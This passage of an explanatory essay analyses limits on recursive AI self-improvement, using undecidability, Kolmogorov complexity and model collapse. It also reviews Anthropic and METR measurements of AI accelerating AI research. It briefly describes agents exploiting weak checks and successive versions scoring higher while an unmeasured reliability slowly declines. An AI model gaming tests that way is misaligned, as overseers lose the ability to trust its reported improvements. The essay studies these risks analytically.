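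The calculation is different for a fault that affects every round in the same way. Suppose each accepted change improves the score but makes the system 0.5% less reliable in some respect that the test does not cover. Nobody would notice such a small loss by comparing a version with its predecessor, but after 100 changes the system would have lost 39% of its original reliability. Comparing the latest version with the first would reveal the decline only if someone measured that reliability. Keeping old versions does not help as long as the new ones score higher on every available test.

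The experiments so far support the optimistic view over short periods. The gains of both coding systems shrank on new tasks but did not disappear, and A-Evolve-Training corrected course when its two scores diverged. These results don't rule out a slow decline in something nobody measured. The longest runs produced tens or a few hundred agents, and people chose the goal and protected the test. A system that went through thousands of updates, or helped design its own tests, would have many more opportunities to drift.

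Most of these faults have nothing to do with undecidability. They would remain even if every program had to finish within an hour, so that a tester could always find out whether it halts by waiting. Luck could still inflate scores on small samples, faulty tests would still reject correct solutions, models could still reproduce answers from training, and agents could still exploit weak checks. Larger samples, new tasks and better tests can reduce these measurement errors.

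The one-hour rule would, however, end the drift that Moser and colleagues describe, provided the test allowed the full hour, because no right answer could then arrive after the test had stopped. Without such a rule, even a longer test may be too short. In their four-task example, the failures are wrong answers, so a two-hour test is enough to show which program is best. But if the updated program kept running on the last two tasks instead of answering, the tester could not be sure that it had failed. It might still produce the right answers after three hours or a year, and by Turing's theorem no general method can determine in every case whether it ever will.

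## Undecidable problems and merely hard ones in AI research

Undecidability is only one possible obstacle to a system improving itself. The search for a better system may take too long, the system may lack information about the world, or there may be too few computers to test new ideas. Turing's theorem matters in practice only if it limits improvement before these other obstacles do.

### Five kinds of difficulty

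Here are five tasks that could come up when an AI system works on its successor:

| Task | Kind of difficulty | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge every possible rewrite correctly** | undecidable | nothing, unless the judge may err or leave cases open |
| **Find the best program of up to 100 bits that runs for up to a million steps** | intractable, as far as anyone knows | a method that skips most of the candidates |
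| **Find a faster training routine that passes a fixed set of checks** | hard to find, easy to check | better guesses and more attempts |
| **Learn which of two answers users prefer** | short of information | asking the users |
| **Find out whether a training method works for a very large model** | short of computing power or time | more chips, energy or patience |

The search for the best short program is decidable, because a computer can run every candidate for a million steps and compare the scores. But there are 2^101 − 1, or about 2.5 × 10^30, possible programs of 100 bits or fewer (100 bits is about a dozen characters of text). A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 80 billion years to run them all, nearly six times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster would need 80 million years, and allowing ten more bits would bring the time back to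 about 80 billion.

Nobody has proved that the search has to be this slow. A fast method would exist if every answer that is quick to check were also quick to find, but most computer scientists doubt that this is true. Particular searches can still be much faster than the worst case. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines a restricted kind of self-improving system and reports simulations in which the running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each trial could rule out half of the remaining programs, about 100 trials would cover all 2.5 × 10^30. This shortcut isn't available in a blind search through a list of programs, but engineers rarely search that way.

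The difficulty of a task also depends on exactly what someone asks for. Developers can easily confirm that a new training routine passes a fixed set of checks. But no program can decide, for every pair of old and new routines, whether both give the same results on every possible input.

The proof that no gate can judge every rewrite correctly doesn't show that any of the other tasks is difficult. It rules out a single procedure that works for all of infinitely many cases, but doesn't establish how much computation a particular case requires. A decidable search may need very little computation or far more than is practical.

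An oracle for halting questions would make it easy to find the best 100-bit program. We could write a program that tries all the candidates and halts if one scores above 90, ask the oracle whether it halts, and narrow down the answer with similar questions. The oracle could also replace large training runs, since those runs are computations. But it couldn't reveal which answers users prefer if nobody had ever asked them, so a lack of information can stop even a system with no computational limits.

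### Information in a closed system

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A text of a million 0s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most texts have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to go around. Of all texts of a given length written in 0s and 1s, fewer than one in 1,000 have a program more than ten bits shorter than the text. Changing the programming language alters the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

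The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no program can calculate this for every text. A program shorter than the best one found so far might still be running, and there is no general way to find out whether it will eventually print the text and stop. But we can often prove limits on a text's complexity without calculating it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* describes arguments from complexity as one of the Gödel-inspired challenges to the idea of self-improving minds. The challenge applies to systems that improve without outside help. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of this kind of recursive self-improvement, in which agents work out for themselves how to improve. He excluded agents that change at random and face an outside test of fitness, and agents that receive information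 about how to improve.

A program that meets these conditions, and uses no random numbers, gains information only logarithmically. Its thousandth version may look nothing like the original. But anyone could recreate that version from the original program and the number 1,000, by running the original until it had rewritten itself 1,000 times. The complexity of version t is therefore at most the complexity of the original, plus a fixed amount for these instructions, plus the space needed to write down t. One standard way of writing t takes at most

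*log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 1*

bits. For a trillion rewrites, this comes to about 52 bits, less than seven characters of ordinary text.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't rule out large improvements in a closed program. The builder that doubled T to produce stronger halting detectors was closed, and each new detector settled more cases than the last. DeepMind's AlphaZero began in 2017 with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and became stronger than the best earlier programs by playing against itself. Someone with the training program, the rules and the random numbers could recreate its final weights exactly, so by this measure its training added almost no information except the random numbers.

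Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, so it does not measure most of what AlphaZero gained from training, which was speed. The rules of the game and the training program already determined which moves AlphaZero would eventually prefer, but finding those moves took an enormous number of games. Once trained, it could choose a strong move in seconds.

Gaining information doesn't guarantee improvement. A program that records a coin toss each time it rewrites itself gains one bit of information per rewrite but becomes no better at anything.

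In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann looked for a measure closer to ability. He noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have evolved into more complex forms. According to Zhang and colleagues, he proposed a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they may build more complex ones without end. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", not how elaborately a machine is built. He never defined this exactly, so his proposal gives no theorem to compare with the logarithmic limit, but his measure is closer to what people want from a successor.

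### Strong predictors that nobody can prove strong

The logarithmic limit matters more for a task that requires complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg showed that prediction can be such a task. Each of his predictors receives the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. A program generates the sequence, and a predictor learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

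No predictor can learn every sequence. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. This program needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would also have a complexity below n, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence that it cannot learn.

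Such predictors exist. For n = 100, the predictor runs all 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits in parallel, and it has built in the number of them that produce digits forever. It waits until that many programs have produced enough digits, picks one that matches the sequence so far, and guesses that program's next digit. Eventually only the endless programs remain, and the guesses are always right.

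The extra fact is a number with at most 31 digits. No program can calculate the corresponding number for every n. If one could, we could build the predictor from n alone, and it would be far too simple to be so strong. Undecidability and a lack of information are the same obstacle here, since someone who already had the number could write it into the program, but the program cannot reliably work it out.

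Legg also connects strong prediction with Gödel's theorem. For any sound proof system, there is a level of strength above which predictors exist but no proof in the system establishes that any particular predictor is that strong. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Choose a number n, and write a program that searches through all proofs for one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n.
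2. When the search finds such a proof, print that predictor.
3. This program needs only the proof system, the search instructions and the number n. Suppose the fixed parts take 10,000 bits. A million takes about 30 bits to write, so if n is a million, the whole program has about 10,030 bits.
4. If the search succeeded, the complexity of the predictor would be at most about 10,030. But a predictor of that strength needs a complexity of about a million.
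5. So there is no such proof.

A Gödel machine, which accepts only proven improvements, would therefore reject every predictor above a certain strength if it required a proof of that strength. A closed program of 10,000 bits also couldn't produce such a predictor in a realistic number of rewrites. If n is a million, it would need roughly 2^990,000 rewrites.

These limits are real, but they depend on an extreme standard. Legg's predictor must learn every sequence below a given complexity, including those whose next digit takes a trillion years to calculate. A much simpler predictor can still learn many complicated sequences. For example, Legg describes one that always guesses 0, which learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. A useful AI system needs to predict language, software or the weather, but it doesn't need to learn every sequence a program could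 produce.

### Models trained on their own output

Today's language models learn from examples, so a series of models can lose information if each learns only from the previous one's output. Suppose each model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next, and a rare word should appear in one sentence in 1,000 on average. The chance that it appears in none of them is about 37%. If that happens, and each model produces only words it has seen, no later model can recover the word. Other rare words will disappear in the same way, and no new ones will replace them.

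Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Shumailov and others in which successive generations of models deteriorated as their training data filled with the output of earlier ones. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a loss of information in the training data, and argue that it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

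The loss in the example is permanent only because each generation learns entirely from the previous one. If every generation also learned from 100 new sentences written by people, the missing word would have about a 63% chance of returning within ten generations. But a little outside data may not be enough for continued progress. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Dohmatob and others that even a very small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

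The simple argument also assumes that the successor imitates everything its predecessor wrote. A system that selects its training examples can do better. Suppose a model finds the factors of a large number in only one of 100 attempts. If a program multiplies the proposed factors and keeps only the correct ones, the successor learns from successes instead of from a typical sample. The rules of arithmetic already implied the answers, but the first model could not reliably produce them. The system still needs a supply of varied problems, or it may become very good at only a few.

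Zhang and colleagues report that models asked to criticise and revise their own work usually stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, their revisions often make correct reasoning worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this by running its agents' code against tests that people had written.

Most real systems are open in this sense, because they receive new text, run programs, consult users and carry out experiments. One digital photograph can contain millions of bits, while a closed program could gain only 52 from a trillion rewrites. Many of the photograph's bits may be useless noise, but the logarithmic limit does not apply to open systems. They have to find information worth learning, which can be slow and expensive.

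Only some of this work can be checked automatically. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent progress has come mostly in areas such as coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers there. He compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone picking up the sound from its own loudspeaker. Since the agents are copies with the same training, they tend to choose similar tasks and ideas.

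Salvaggio's main evidence is a July 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. This suggests that a system can be excellent at improving a score and still poor at choosing what to investigate.

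### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a test of the kind that suits AI systems best. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Tom's Hardware notes that all of these figures are self-reported and unaudited.

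Faster training code is hard to find but easy to check, since the model can time each attempt. The result is strong evidence that AI systems can make progress on such tasks without solving an undecidable problem. But making one routine 52 times faster doesn't speed up AI research as a whole by the same factor. If the routine takes up half of a training run's time and nothing else changes, the whole run becomes slightly less than twice as fast.

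Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models Anthropic deploys. An idea that succeeds in a small experiment may need a large one to confirm it, and no proof about halting changes what the larger experiment costs.

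The company's evidence about research as a whole is less direct. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median employee estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that this increase means each researcher's output has at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. He says this is his own view and that some of his colleagues disagree.

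Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it. The company had become less confident in this judgement because its models were approaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

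### METR's outside assessment

METR studied the same question between August and October 2026, with much better access than most outsiders had. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

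The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that people still did most of the research, with AI assistance.

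METR compared the present pace of research with the past pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. So METR's central estimate does not contradict Anthropic's earlier statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace.

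In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR was less sure than Anthropic that those models were below the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

Infobae reports two warnings from METR about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to staff members' estimates that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. A large gain on one person's tasks might not speed up the whole company, because other work may still take as long as before.

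The evidence is also hard to check. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

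### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Progress can become faster without starting the runaway process that Good described. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback loop in their model has three links:

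1. A more capable model adds to research effort.
2. More research effort makes the algorithms more efficient, so that training needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability.
3. With the same computing power, more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model.

A loop exists whenever all three links work, but it may be too weak to sustain acceleration. For example, ideas may become harder to find, so that each improvement leads to a smaller one. The loop's strength is the product of its links' strengths, and acceleration sustains itself only if that product is greater than 1.

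Cunningham and colleagues estimate the third link from the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. For the second link, they use evidence that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and assume that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each extra point of capability added at least 15% to research effort.

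The first link is the hardest to estimate. The calculation starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. The index score of Anthropic's models then rose by 16 points and the company's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, well below 15%.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher. At 9%, the extra research eventually adds about 0.6 of a point, that gain adds 0.36, and so on, until the total gain levels off at about 2.5 points. At 15%, each point would produce another full point, and the gains would never run out.

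The loop may have been even weaker than the 9% figure implies, because the fourfold increase is probably an overestimate and human work is only one part of research effort. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, for example, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

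This doesn't conflict with METR's finding that the pace doubled. A loop too weak to keep accelerating on its own can still add a great deal to progress while companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop could sustain itself in a narrow set of abilities, such as optimising code for a benchmark, but not in those that matter to the wider economy.

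### The bottlenecks these studies name

Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues discuss what could slow AI research down. Most of their examples fit the kinds of difficulty already described:

| Possible bottleneck | Named by | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing worthwhile problems and experiments** | Anthropic; Cunningham and colleagues | hard to find and slow to check |
| **People's time to review AI-written code** | Anthropic | short of time |
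| **Good training data** | Cunningham and colleagues | short of information |
| **Computing power for training and experiments** | Anthropic; Cunningham and colleagues | short of computing power |
| **Energy and chip production** | Anthropic | short of computing power |
| **Improvements that become harder to find** | Cunningham and colleagues | hard to find |
| **Political opposition, for instance to data centres** | Cunningham and colleagues | none of the five |

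Some of these limits could become important quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI systems produced ideas ten times as fast but the company had no more chips, most of the new ideas would have to wait to be tested. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

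METR was more optimistic about the pace of progress. According to Infobae, METR found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

None of these sources describes undecidability as a bottleneck. The nearest candidate is code review, because no automatic reviewer can decide for every program whether it does what its programmers intended. But Anthropic is concerned that people may not be able to read code as fast as Claude writes it, and even an imperfect reviewer can help with that. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on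 the claude.ai website, so it could improve a great deal before undecidability became the obstacle.
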